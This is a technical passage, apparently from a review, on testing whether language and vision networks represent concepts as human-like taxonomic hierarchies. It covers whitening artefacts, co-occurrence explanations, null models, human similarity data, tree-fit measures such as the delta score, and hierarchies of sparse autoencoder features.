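To prove this, subtract the mean and stack the vectors in a table X with one row per concept. Assume that the vectors vary in k − 1 independent directions, the most that k centered points can have. The covariance matrix is XᵀX / k, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. The dot products between the whitened vectors are the entries of

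G = X (XᵀX / k)⁺ Xᵀ = k × P

The raised plus sign marks an inverse taken only over the directions in which the concepts vary. P is the projection onto the span of the columns of X. Centering makes each column add up to zero, and the columns span k − 1 dimensions, so their span contains every list of k numbers that adds up to zero. Projecting a list onto that space subtracts the list's average from each entry. P therefore has 1 − 1/k on the diagonal and −1/k everywhere else.

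Each whitened vector thus has a squared length of k − 1, and any two have a dot product of −1. Their squared distance is

(k − 1) + (k − 1) + 2 = 2k

for every pair. Eight concepts would all be exactly 4 apart, with a cosine distance of 1.14 between any two. Nothing about the network remains in the table of dissimilarities, so any tree drawn from it is arbitrary.

An arbitrary tree can still score better than it should because of how the clustering software breaks ties. For example, a program might always take the first tied pair in the table. If the eight creatures from the planted taxonomy are listed in order from A to H, average linkage would then join A with B, add C, add D, and so on. That tree contains two of the six planted clades, AB and ABCD, only because of the list order. Repeating the analysis with the concepts in random order would expose the problem.

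Park and colleagues' study doesn't fall under this case. They whitened about 256,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, and that many points can be equally far apart only in 255,999 dimensions or more. However, whitening still fixes the typical cosine. If k whitened vectors in d dimensions are equally long, the root-mean-square cosine between them is

√[(k − d) / (d × (k − 1))]

For Gemma this is 0.022, the same as for random vectors and the lowest possible value for so many vectors of equal length. Whitening therefore makes the vocabulary vectors as close to perpendicular, on average, as they can be in that space. It doesn't determine which pairs are more similar than average, so those differences can still reflect a taxonomy.

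The right angles depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues only subtracted the mean, the cosines between parent vectors and parent-child differences were no longer close to 0. The model's output doesn't determine which scale to use, so the right angles result from both the model and the chosen scale.

An auditor with 50 concepts should therefore either skip whitening or estimate the covariance from a separate sample with many more vectors than dimensions.

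### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchy in Gemma's vectors is real, but they explain it by how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, they compute

M = 2 × (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together and PᵢPⱼ is the probability expected by chance. M is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that meet three times as often.

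In English Wikipedia, the average M fell steeply with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. The fitted curve is

f(s) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235s)

where s is the number of steps. It gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two steps and 0.01 for four.

Word2vec, an older method for making word vectors, learns from these statistics. The dot products of its vectors approximate M, so the strongest patterns in M become the main directions in which the vectors vary. Nava and Wyart prove that in a regular tree, any positive, steadily falling curve makes broad distinctions stronger than narrow ones. In a tree of four concepts, for example, bird and fish are two steps apart, as are tree and flower, and each animal is four steps from each plant.

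| Pattern | Bird | Fish | Tree | Flower | Strength | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | + | + | + | + | f(0) + f(2) + 2f(4) | 2.16 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) | 2.11 |
| Bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | f(0) − f(2) | 1.80 |
| Tree against flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | f(0) − f(2) | 1.80 |

The split between animals and plants is stronger than the split between bird and fish by 2 × [f(2) − f(4)], which is positive whenever f is decreasing. Saxe and colleagues found the same order in a simple network that learned from a list of items and their properties, but here counts of neighboring words are enough to produce it.

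The curve also shows that cosines can be small even in a perfect taxonomy. Bird and fish would have a cosine of 0.085, and bird and tree 0.007. Both pairs are nearly at right angles, but average linkage would still recover the taxonomy from the difference between their cosines. With random variation of 0.022, the link between bird and fish would be distinguishable from chance, but a link across four steps would not.

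### From word2vec to Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on small trees from WordNet. After removing ambiguous words and words that Gemma splits into several tokens, they had 11,735 concepts. They sampled up to 5,000 trees under each of 21 root concepts, such as "organism" and "cognition". Each tree had 15 concepts, with two branches at every branching point.

For each tree, the test compared the k strongest patterns in the network's similarities with the k strongest patterns the theory predicts. The score is 1 if the two sets of patterns span the same space, and it averages k/15 for random patterns. Both word2vec and Gemma 2B scored well above a baseline that shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary. They also beat a stricter baseline that kept each tree's own 15 vectors but shuffled their positions, so the fit depends on where each vector sits in the tree. Gemma's results were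 similar with and without whitening, so they don't depend on the scale the way the right angles do.

They then built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and ran Park and colleagues' test on them. The difference between each child vector and its parent was again nearly at right angles to the parent. No language model had produced these vectors, so passing the test can't show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

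A hierarchy can therefore be real without the model computing it separately. People write about birds and fish in similar contexts, and a model that predicts text well has to reflect this. Its vectors will form a tree even if no part of the model stores the fact that a bird is an animal. The tree's origin matters only if auditors want to know whether the model reasons with the categories, and finding out takes a behavioral test like Sobotka and colleagues' property induction.

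The theory's proofs cover word2vec but not the training of large language models, and they require regular trees, which WordNet's usually aren't. Gemma's agreement with the theory is only a correlation. Sobotka and colleagues came closer to a causal test by removing the shared properties from the training text. No sentence in that experiment named two creatures, so concepts can become similar by sharing neighboring words, without appearing together.

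### Training on images and intermediate layers

If text is enough to produce the hierarchy, adding images should change it little. Consistent with this, *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (July 2025) compared text-only models with counterparts also trained on images and found no significant difference in their taxonomic knowledge. However, a model that starts from another model's weights will inherit much of its geometry. A copy of the text-only model given the same amount of extra training on text would show how much similarity to expect without images. The models trained on images often did better on text questions that required taxonomic knowledge, so models with nearly the same categories can still differ in how well they use them.

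Most audits use intermediate layers, where Park and colleagues' whitening method doesn't apply because it relies on the output layer's token vectors. Nava and Wyart checked the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with single-word prompts such as "Cat". The hierarchy was stronger than in the shuffled baselines but much weaker than in the output layer. They didn't try other layers or full sentences, so the weak result may partly be due to the prompts.

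They also cite an April 2026 study by Sakata and colleagues, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, as evidence from hidden layers. In it, linear maps predicted the vectors of general concepts from those of more specific ones. The reference taxonomy helps determine these maps, as it does Goodfire's learned subspace, so a good fit is evidence only if it holds for concepts left out of the fitting.

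### Null models for an audit

No single null model covers all of these problems. Four are useful, and each exposes a different kind of false pass.

| Null model | What the auditor does | False pass it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the concepts' names to the leaves at random | A score that any tree of the same shape would often get |
| Random categories | Runs the whole procedure on groups of unrelated words | Groups that the fitting or whitening creates |
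| Untrained network | Runs the same prompts through a copy with random weights | Similarity that comes from shared tokens or from the processing |
| Word counts | Builds a tree from co-occurrence alone | A claim that the network adds something to the text statistics |

Shuffled labels are the cheapest, because the auditor can reuse the finished tree. If b of B shuffled trees match the reference at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

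(1 + b) / (1 + B)

With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. Every shuffled tree keeps the shape of the original, so the test also accounts for algorithms that force balanced trees.

Real categories can beat shuffled labels for reasons other than meaning. If all the animals in an audit have rare names and all the tools have common ones, word frequency could separate them, and shuffling the labels would destroy that pattern too. The random categories should therefore match the real ones in word frequency and number of tokens per word. If the random categories form clades as often as the real ones do, the audit hasn't shown that the network groups concepts by meaning.

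An untrained network is an especially useful baseline for names that share tokens. "Blackbird" and "bluebird" may have similar vectors before training because both contain "bird", in which case a tree that pairs them would be weak evidence of what the network learned.

Even if a network's tree matches the reference no better than a tree built from word counts, it can still group every concept as the network's makers intended. In that case, it passes an audit that checks only grouping.

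## Objects sorted by people and by vision networks

WordNet has no sampling error, because lexicographers decided where each word belongs. Researchers can also build a human tree by asking people which objects are alike and clustering their answers. This kind of tree does have sampling error, so a poor match with a network's tree may come from disagreement among the people asked.

### Alien objects and cophenetic correlation

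In *Transfer of View-Manifold Learning to Similarity Perception of Novel Objects*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed participants pictures of 41 invented "alien" objects and asked them to repeatedly merge the two most similar groups, as an agglomerative algorithm does. For the networks, the researchers used cosine distance and single linkage, in which the distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members.

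They compared two networks. AlexNet had learned to classify photographs. The other, OPnet, started as a copy of AlexNet and received further training on sets of three images: two views of one object and a view of a different object from the same category. The training reduced the quantity

max{0, D(same object) − D(different objects) + 0.1}

where D is the cosine distance between two images. The penalty disappears once the two views of the same object are closer together than the different objects by at least 0.1. The idea was to imitate how people see an object from many angles as they walk around it. The training images showed things like cars and chairs, and none of the aliens.

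Lin and colleagues compared the trees using cophenetic distance, the height at which the branches of two objects first join. They measured how well two trees match by correlating these distances across all pairs of objects. The rank correlation with the human tree was 0.460 for AlexNet and 0.659 for OPnet.

"Cophenetic correlation" usually refers to a check on a single tree, the correlation between its cophenetic distances and the original dissimilarities. It is 0.98 for the five animals clustered by average linkage at the start, so the tree distorts their dissimilarities very little.

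Cophenetic correlation has some weaknesses as a score for comparing two trees. The 41 objects form 820 pairs, but a tree has only 40 merging heights, so the pairs are far from independent. The score also depends on the order of merges in unrelated parts of the tree. Suppose two people both build ((AB)(CD)), but one merges A with B first and the other merges C with D first. If height is defined as the order of merging, the rank correlation between their trees is 0.92, although the branching is identical. Like any correlation over all pairs, the score can also stay high when the finest branches are wrong.

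Lin and colleagues give one human tree and don't report how much individual people's trees differed from it. OPnet would be as good as a second group of people if two groups agreed at only 0.66, but OPnet would fall well short if they agreed at 0.95.

### Similarity ratings and reweighted features

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, collected enough ratings to estimate how reliable the human judgments were. They used six sets of 120 images: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs of images from 0 to 10, with ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set.

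When the researchers clustered the animal ratings, the tree had an intuitive taxonomic structure, but the tree from VGG, the best image network they tested, did not. They judged this by eye and did not calculate a tree distance, so it is unclear how many groups were missing from VGG's tree.

They then gave each of the network's features a weight. If fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i, the new similarity between images i and j is

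s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

The researchers chose the weights that best predicted the human ratings, with a penalty on large weights. The tree built from the reweighted features recovered nearly all of the human tree's taxonomic structure.

The weights were fitted to the human ratings, so this match could be a false pass, which was also a risk with Goodfire's learned subspace. The next table compares two tests on held-out data. The first used new pairs of images, but each image could also appear in training pairs. The second used pairs in which the images were new too. The figures are shares of the variance in human ratings.

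| Images | Human reliability | Original features | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 90% | 58% | 84% | 74% |
| Automobiles | 83% | 51% | 79% | 58% |
| Mixed | 70% | 37% | 72% | 54% |
| Furniture | 65% | 19% | 67% | 35% |
| Vegetables | 62% | 27% | 52% | 35% |
| Fruits | 57% | 27% | 53% | 36% |

Reweighting still helped with new images, but much less. For furniture, the improvement over the original features fell from 48 percentage points to 16.

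The weights also transferred poorly between domains. Weights learned from fruits explained only 14 percent of the variance for animals, compared with 58 percent for the original features. Peterson and colleagues report scores of 53 to 63 percent for weights learned from five sets and tested on the sixth. Those scores are hard to accept as reported, because the 63 percent for fruits is higher than both the human reliability and the score of weights fitted directly to fruits. The scores are also lowest when animals, the easiest set, are left out and highest when fruits or vegetables are left out, as would happen if they measured the fit to the five training sets instead of the sixth.

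A behavioral experiment gives better evidence that reweighting captured something real. The researchers applied the weights to new images from the same domains, clustered them, and asked other people to learn the resulting categories by trial and error. They learned categories based on the reweighted features more easily than those based on the original features.

### WordNet depth and texture words

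Newer vision networks recognize objects far better than AlexNet or VGG. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) measured how specific their categories are by comparing them with WordNet. They represented each of 100 classes by its weights in the network's last layer and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. They then connected the classes with a maximum spanning tree, which is the set of 99 links that joins all the classes without loops and has the highest total similarity. Single-linkage clustering merges groups along these same links.

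Each link is scored by the level of the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes. "Entity" is at level 1, "object" at level 3, and "wheeled vehicle" at level 8. The network's similarity depth is the average over all the links. Eight classifiers scored between 7.1 and 7.6, and trees built from WordNet's own similarities scored about 8.5. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, scored 7.8. DINOv2 scored 7.7, although its training used neither class labels nor text.

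The networks therefore link classes that usually have something specific in common. It is hard to judge how impressive this is without the score for random links, which Filus and colleagues do not give. WordNet also has more levels for some kinds of objects than for others. A golden retriever is at level 18 and a garbage truck at level 12, so a set of classes with many dogs can score higher than one with many trucks.

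Individual links are more informative than the average. One network linked "coral reef" to "rock beauty", a reef fish, although the most specific category they share is "object". It probably did so because photographs often show them together.

The measure hardly tests the broad categories. If the 100 classes fell into five broad categories and the links kept each category connected, only four of the 99 links would join different categories. A network could get those four badly wrong and still have a good average.

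de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, used categories of textures instead of objects. Their 5,640 images came with labels based on people's descriptions, such as "striped" or "woven", in 47 classes of equal size. For each of 12 networks, they calculated how strongly its features vary together across an image, clustered the results by Ward linkage, and cut the tree into 47 groups.

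Knowing an image's cluster gave at most about 2.7 bits of information about its class, out of a possible 5.5. That is as much as a perfect division into six or seven equal groups would give. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because a texture can be both striped and woven but a cluster tree puts it in only one place.

The researchers also compared these scores with Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well a network predicts brain activity and behavior in object recognition, and found no significant correlation. The correlation with the average Brain-Score was −0.13, but with only 12 networks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

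### Broad and narrow comparisons

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested broad and narrow categories separately. Nature published the study in November 2025. The researchers showed 473 people three images at a time and asked which was the odd one out. The other two images are the leaves that should join first in a rooted tree, so the answers can be used to test a network without any clustering. A network's odd one out is the image left over after pairing the two it represents as most similar, and random guessing would match a person's choice 33 percent of the time.

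In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of picking the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they give more weight to background color and texture.

The researchers then retrained the networks to match human judgments more closely. They first adjusted one large network, the teacher, to predict an existing collection of human odd-one-out answers. They clustered the teacher's vectors for a large set of photographs and drew new sets of three images, two from one cluster and the third from another. The other networks learned to imitate the teacher's similarities for these images. The table shows how often the networks chose the same image as most people, before and after this training.

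| Images compared | Before | After | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Before retraining, the networks were weakest on the broad comparisons, which Filus and colleagues' average hardly measures. One classifier scored 36 percent, little better than guessing. In that network, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. After retraining, the lizards were closer to other animals.

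Muttenthaler and colleagues say that the networks learned a hierarchy without explicit training on one. But the sets of three images contained part of a hierarchy, because two images in each set always came from the same cluster. Comparing the networks with the teacher's clusters would therefore partly test for structure the researchers had put in. The answers from the 473 people are stronger evidence because they were not used in training.

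### How far people agree

The last column of that table measures human reliability. The researchers held out one person's answer at a time and checked whether it matched the majority of the others. A network can exceed this figure, which is often called a ceiling, without being more humanlike than a person.

Suppose 60 percent of people would choose the starfish, and the rest are evenly divided between the fox and the cat. If ties are broken at random, one person matches the majority of four others about 49 percent of the time, while a network that always chooses the starfish matches the majority of five people about 77 percent of the time. The network does better because it always gives the most popular answer, and individual people often don't. The retrained networks' scores of 66 to 69 percent on broad comparisons, against 62 percent for people, therefore don't show that the networks have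 reached the limit.

For averaged similarity ratings, a better limit comes from dividing the participants at random into two halves. If the two average tables have a correlation of h, the reliability of the full average is

R = 2h / (1 + h)

and even a perfect model would be expected to reach a correlation of only √R with it. For h = 0.7, the limit is 0.91. For trees, the researcher can build one from each half and score the two against each other with the same tree distance as the network. Redrawing whole participants with replacement also gives clade support for the human tree. An intended clade that people themselves produce in only half of the resampled trees is a poor reason to fail a network.

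Averaging can also hide differences in how people sort. If half of the participants put whales with sharks and the other half put them with cows, the average places whales midway between the two, producing a tree that hardly any participant would accept. Resampling shows this problem as low support, but finding the cause requires a separate tree for each group.

Expertise also changes people's categories. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 trees was. The two groups' typicality ratings had different structures, and for both groups the best examples were not simply the most average trees. Sorting experiments have found differences as well. Commercial fishermen's groupings of ocean fish matched the scientific classification less closely than novices' did, possibly because the fishermen grouped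 fish by how people catch or use them.

Anthropologists have also asked Menominee, Maya and other groups in the United States and Central America to sort local animals and plants into piles. Trees built from the piles by average linkage had a mean correlation of 0.75 with evolutionary classifications at the level of everyday kinds, and about 0.5 when higher levels were included. The Itza' Maya grouped swallows with swifts, as Sun's bird network did, although the two are not closely related.

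### Do the concepts form a tree at all?

No single tree can be right if people sort animals in several ways at once. *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy*, by McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe, shows this with people's ratings of 50 mammals on 85 properties. Clustering puts the weasel with other small mammals, such as the squirrel and the rat, but the weasel is almost as similar to the fox and some other predators, which are in a different part of the tree. Moving the weasel next to those predators would misrepresent its similarity to the small mammals instead.

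An earlier study found that a tree predicted people's judgments about mammals better than the other structures tested. In a later experiment with animals including the rat, the fox and the weasel, the tree predicted poorly which animals people thought would share a new biological property. People also rated a bird and a mammal as more alike if the two were similar in size or ferocity.

A distinction that applies in several branches of a tree, such as predator versus prey, is called cross-cutting. In the following made-up example, the dissimilarity between two animals increases by 0.5 if one is a bird and the other a mammal, and by 0.3 if one is a predator and the other is prey.

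| | Sparrow | Cat | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Sparrow** | | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Cat** | | | 0.3 |

Average linkage joins the two birds at 0.3, the two mammals at 0.3, and the two groups at 0.65. It would produce the same tree if every bird were 0.65 from every mammal and the predators had nothing in common. Resampling wouldn't reveal the difference, because with enough data the birds would have 100 percent support in both cases.

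The four-point condition distinguishes the two cases. For four leaves, it compares the three sums of distances that the Evo 2 example used to find the right pairs. If a tree separates A and B from C and D, the paths from A to C and from B to D both cross the internal branch, as do the paths from A to D and from B to C. The paths from A to B and from C to D don't cross it, so the two largest sums must be equal. A table of distances exactly fits some tree if and only if every set of four leaves passes this test.

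For the four animals, the sums are:

- hawk–sparrow and cat–mouse: 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6
- hawk–cat and sparrow–mouse: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- hawk–mouse and sparrow–cat: 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6

The two largest differ by 0.6, so no tree fits. Real data never fit perfectly, and the delta score measures how badly four leaves fail:

δ = (largest − middle) / (largest − smallest)

δ is 0 for a perfect tree and 1 when the two smallest sums are equal. Here it is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. In the version where every bird is 0.65 from every mammal, the sums are 0.6, 1.3 and 1.3, so δ is 0. If the three sums differed only through symmetrical random errors, δ would average 0.5.

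An analyst can average δ over all sets of four leaves. With 50 mammals, there are 230,300 such sets. Averaging separately for each concept, over only the sets that include it, shows which concepts fit the tree badly. The weasel would probably be one of them.

The delta score depends on the dissimilarity measure. If the two distinctions were perpendicular directions in a network's vectors, with the same lengths of 0.5 and 0.3, the Euclidean distance from hawk to mouse would be 0.58 instead of 0.8. The delta score would fall to 0.29, although the animals have the same two cross-cutting properties. The score is also unreliable near a polytomy, where all three sums are almost equal. Sums of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give a delta score of 0.5, but the differences between them may be only noise.

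A split network is a diagram that shows the conflict. Each split is drawn as a set of parallel lines, so two splits that can't belong to the same tree form a box. The four animals are at the corners of a rectangle with sides of 0.5 and 0.3, and the shortest path along the sides between any two animals equals their distance in the table. Common methods arrange the leaves around a circle and use only splits that divide it into two arcs, so they can't show every combination of splits. For example, dividing each of the four kinds of animal into large and small would make eight kinds, but three cuts across a circle produce at most six arcs, so at least one of the three distinctions would be missing or distorted.

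McClelland and colleagues prefer singular value decomposition, the method that Saxe and colleagues used to explain how networks learn. It represents the difference between predators and prey as one pattern shared by birds and mammals. If the birds instead differed in one property and the mammals in another, it would find two patterns, one for each branch. On the 50 mammals, a version that uses only a few properties per pattern found separate distinctions for living in water, being a predator, and size. The killer whale and the blue whale are together on living in water and far apart on being a predator.

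In an audit, a network can have a high delta score without having failed, because its categories may cut across one another as much as people's do. In that case, a single tree is too simple a summary, and testing each intended category separately is safer.

### When unlike systems produce the same tree

A network can also match a human tree by using the wrong features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Representational Similarity Analysis correlates two systems' tables of dissimilarities, and a tree built from such a table can have the same problem.

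In one experiment, researchers trained one network on ordinary images from ten categories and a second on the same images with one pixel changed, in a position that indicated the category. The second network learned to rely on the pixel, and its accuracy was near chance without it. The researchers had chosen the positions so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart. On images with the pixel, the two networks' dissimilarities matched about as well as those of two normally trained networks.

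This required knowing the first network's dissimilarities in advance, so it is unlikely to happen by accident. Another experiment needed only the category hierarchy. The researchers placed the pixels for living things near one another and away from those for inanimate objects, and likewise grouped the pixels for humans and for animals. The resulting network matched recordings from the human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. When they placed the pixels at random, the match was significantly worse.

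Ordinary photographs can have similar confounds. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, color and texture more than either resembles an airplane, so a network that used only one of these features could still produce a sensible tree. Shuffling the labels wouldn't expose this, because it only tests whether the match is due to chance. The experiments don't show that normally trained networks rely on such shortcuts, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to find the responsible feature in real images.

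The match can also depend on which concepts are in the test. In a simulation, the researchers computed one system's similarities from the Euclidean distance between its inputs and another system's from the cosine. The two systems agreed closely on a set of birds and bicycles but poorly on a set of dogs and airplanes. This is another reason to compare cosine and Euclidean distance again for each new set of concepts.

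The best way to test a suspected feature is to change it and rebuild the tree. For the network that linked the rock beauty to coral reefs, an auditor could use pictures of the fish on a plain background. If the rock beauty's vector then moved next to those of other fish, the original background probably caused the link.

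## Feature hierarchies from sparse autoencoders

A tree of concept vectors covers only the concepts that a researcher thought to include. A sparse autoencoder instead finds recurring patterns in a network's activations, and people then work out what each pattern means. Some patterns are more general than others, so researchers can link them into a hierarchy. Comparing that hierarchy with a human taxonomy takes more steps than comparing two trees, and a flaw called feature absorption can make a category look broken when the network's activations are fine.

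### Rewriting activations as features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list f, then uses f to reconstruct x:

f = σ(W_e(x − b)), x̂ = W_d f + b

W_e, W_d and b are learned weights, and σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each entry corresponds to a feature, which is active on an input if its entry is above zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Each feature has a decoder vector, its column in W_d, which the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the feature's entry in f.

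In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for photographs. The autoencoders represented each 768-number vector with at most 64 of about 6,144 features. On CLIP vectors, the standard autoencoder recovered about 89 percent of the variance.

The branching points in a feature hierarchy are themselves features with their own activations, whereas those in a clustering tree only mark where two groups merge. A feature can have several parents, as a spoon does in WordNet, or none. Two autoencoders can also find different features in the same network, so there is no fixed set of leaves to compare.

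### When "tennis" goes silent

If one feature detects tennis and a more specific one detects tennis rackets, both should be active on a photograph of a tennis racket. In feature absorption, only the racket feature is active. The tennis feature is still active on photographs of tennis courts, so in effect it detects tennis except for rackets.

*A is for Absorption* named the problem and traced it to training for sparsity. Let t be the direction for tennis and r a perpendicular direction for what is specific to rackets, so that a racket photograph has the activation vector t + r. If the racket feature's decoder vector points along r, the autoencoder needs both the tennis and racket features to reconstruct the photograph, but if it points along t + r, the racket feature is enough. With only 64 features allowed, the autoencoder can then use another feature in place of the tennis feature to reduce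 some other error. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to training objectives that treat each input separately and so don't reward using the same features consistently across inputs.

The example also shows why clustering decoder vectors is a poor way to find the hierarchy. Without absorption, the decoder vectors for rackets and courts would both be perpendicular to t and to each other, so cosine distance would show no relationship between them. If both features absorbed tennis, their cosine similarity would rise to 0.5 and they would cluster together, so a flaw in the autoencoder would make the tree look better.

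### What a good hierarchy requires

Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements and a score for each. None of the scores needs a human taxonomy.

| Requirement | How they score it |
|---|---|
| A feature has a coherent meaning | Average similarity of the images that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
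| Siblings are similar | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is active too |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | Share of inputs where this holds, when both are active |
| An active parent often has an active child | Share of the parent's active inputs with at least one active child |
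| Parent and child activations rise together | Rank correlation, when at least one child is active |

For a parent p and a child c, the activation implication score is

P(p active | c active)

This detects ordinary absorption. If the tennis feature is silent on 150 of 1,000 images that activate the racket feature, the score is 0.85.

The sibling similarity score represents each child by an average vector e for the 20 images that activate it most, then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of children:

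mean of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The conditional correlation score is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child. It detects what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. Suppose the racket feature has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images, and the tennis feature has 4, 3, 2 and 1. The conditional correlation is −1, even though the implication score is a perfect 1.

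To check the scores, the researchers applied three of them to ImageNet's human-made hierarchy of 1,000 image classes. The child was more specific than its parent in 94 percent of the links, which supports the abstractness score. The average sibling similarity was 0.86, but this should be compared with the similarity of two random features, which on CLIP averages 0.61 for the standard autoencoder and 0.85 for another.

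### Six autoencoders compared

The study compared a standard autoencoder, TopK, with five designs meant to encourage or impose a hierarchy. ActMSAE has to reconstruct each input several times, with 64, 128 and progressively more active features. ArchMSAE has to reconstruct each input from only the first 96 features, then from only the first 288, and so on. EWG-SAE penalizes activity more heavily in some groups of features than in others. MP-SAE picks features one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. H-SAE has a hierarchy built into its architecture.

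For the first five, the researchers used 500,000 images to link features, making one feature the parent of another if at least 90 percent of the child's total activation occurred while the parent was active. They also removed features with huge numbers of children, because a feature that is almost always active would qualify as a parent of nearly everything. They computed the scores on a separate 500,000 images. These are the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs, with the number of parents calculated from the published counts.

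| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Parents per child feature | Features at level 3 or deeper | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 1.5 | 80 | 0.19 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.02 |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.22 |
| ActMSAE | 3,341 | 2.1 | 1,147 | 0.25 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.08 |

MP-SAE is missing because almost none of its features fired together consistently enough to be linked. Most of the hierarchies have only two levels. Features with several parents are common in the four hierarchies that the researchers derived from activations, whereas few nouns in WordNet have more than one parent. The cophenetic correlation is an adapted version that compares the similarity of two features with the depth of their nearest common ancestor. In a two-level hierarchy, it mostly measures whether siblings are alike.

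The standard autoencoder did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so its features contain sensible groups. It did poorly on the scores for activation strength, and its parents were seldom active at the same time as a child. ActMSAE generally did best on these scores, but its siblings overlapped much more. Two siblings were both active on 32 percent of the inputs that activated either one, compared with 2 percent for the standard autoencoder. Some of ActMSAE's extra depth may come from near-duplicate features. Every method had many parents with a negative conditional correlation.

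The 90 percent rule hides some of the ordinary absorption. If a parent feature is inactive on too many of its child's inputs, the hierarchy leaves out the link between them, so that link can't lower the implication score. About two-thirds of the standard autoencoder's features are missing from its hierarchy, and some of them may be missing because the rule excluded their links to parents.

A good score on one requirement can also be misleading. With a different rule for drawing links, MP-SAE did produce a hierarchy, with a sibling similarity of 0.80 compared with 0.65 for random features. But the child was more specific than its parent in only 3 percent of the links, and the parent was active on only 12 percent of the child's inputs.

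The number of features, links and levels hardly changed between training runs, so Grandien and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies are stable. But similar counts don't show that the same links reappeared. To measure that, a researcher would have to match features across the three autoencoders and count how often each link recurs, as biologists do for clades.

Some groups were based on language or appearance more than on the kind of object. One parent feature for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word. Another grouped angels with birds. Whether these are errors depends on the reference taxonomy, as with the bird network's tinamous.

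### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-SAE, which gives each general feature its own small autoencoder for more specific features. The small autoencoder runs only when the general feature is active, and it adds at most one specific feature to the reconstruction. The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed for WordNet categories, in which "corgi" is represented as "dog" plus an extra part.

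Muchane and colleagues trained a hierarchical sparse autoencoder on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed the vectors better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of general features, and showed less absorption on a test that asks which letter a word starts with. Its features also overlapped more between translations of the same sentence. For English and French, an average of 3.8 of the eight most active features matched, compared with 3.1 for the standard autoencoder.

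The evidence for the hierarchy itself is weaker. It consists of examples, such as a marriage feature with children for divorce and engagement, and the researchers chose cases where the specific features were strongly active. When Grandien and colleagues trained H-SAE on images, its abstractness score was close to zero, well below the 50 percent expected by chance. Many of its child features had no recognizable meaning. Their version had 361 general features, while the largest language version had about 16,000, so either the size or the type of data could explain the difference in results.

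*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that one feature can be active whenever another is without being its parent. One feature in the paper's autoencoder was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It was also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the usual test classed the political feature as its child.

They therefore add a second condition. A linear classifier learns to detect the child concept in the network's activations, which gives a direction d\* for that concept. The score for a pair is

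min(d\* · d_child, d\* · d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the two decoder vectors, each of length 1. In the tennis example without absorption, d\* points along t + r, and both products are 0.71. For the time and politics features, the parent's product is much lower.

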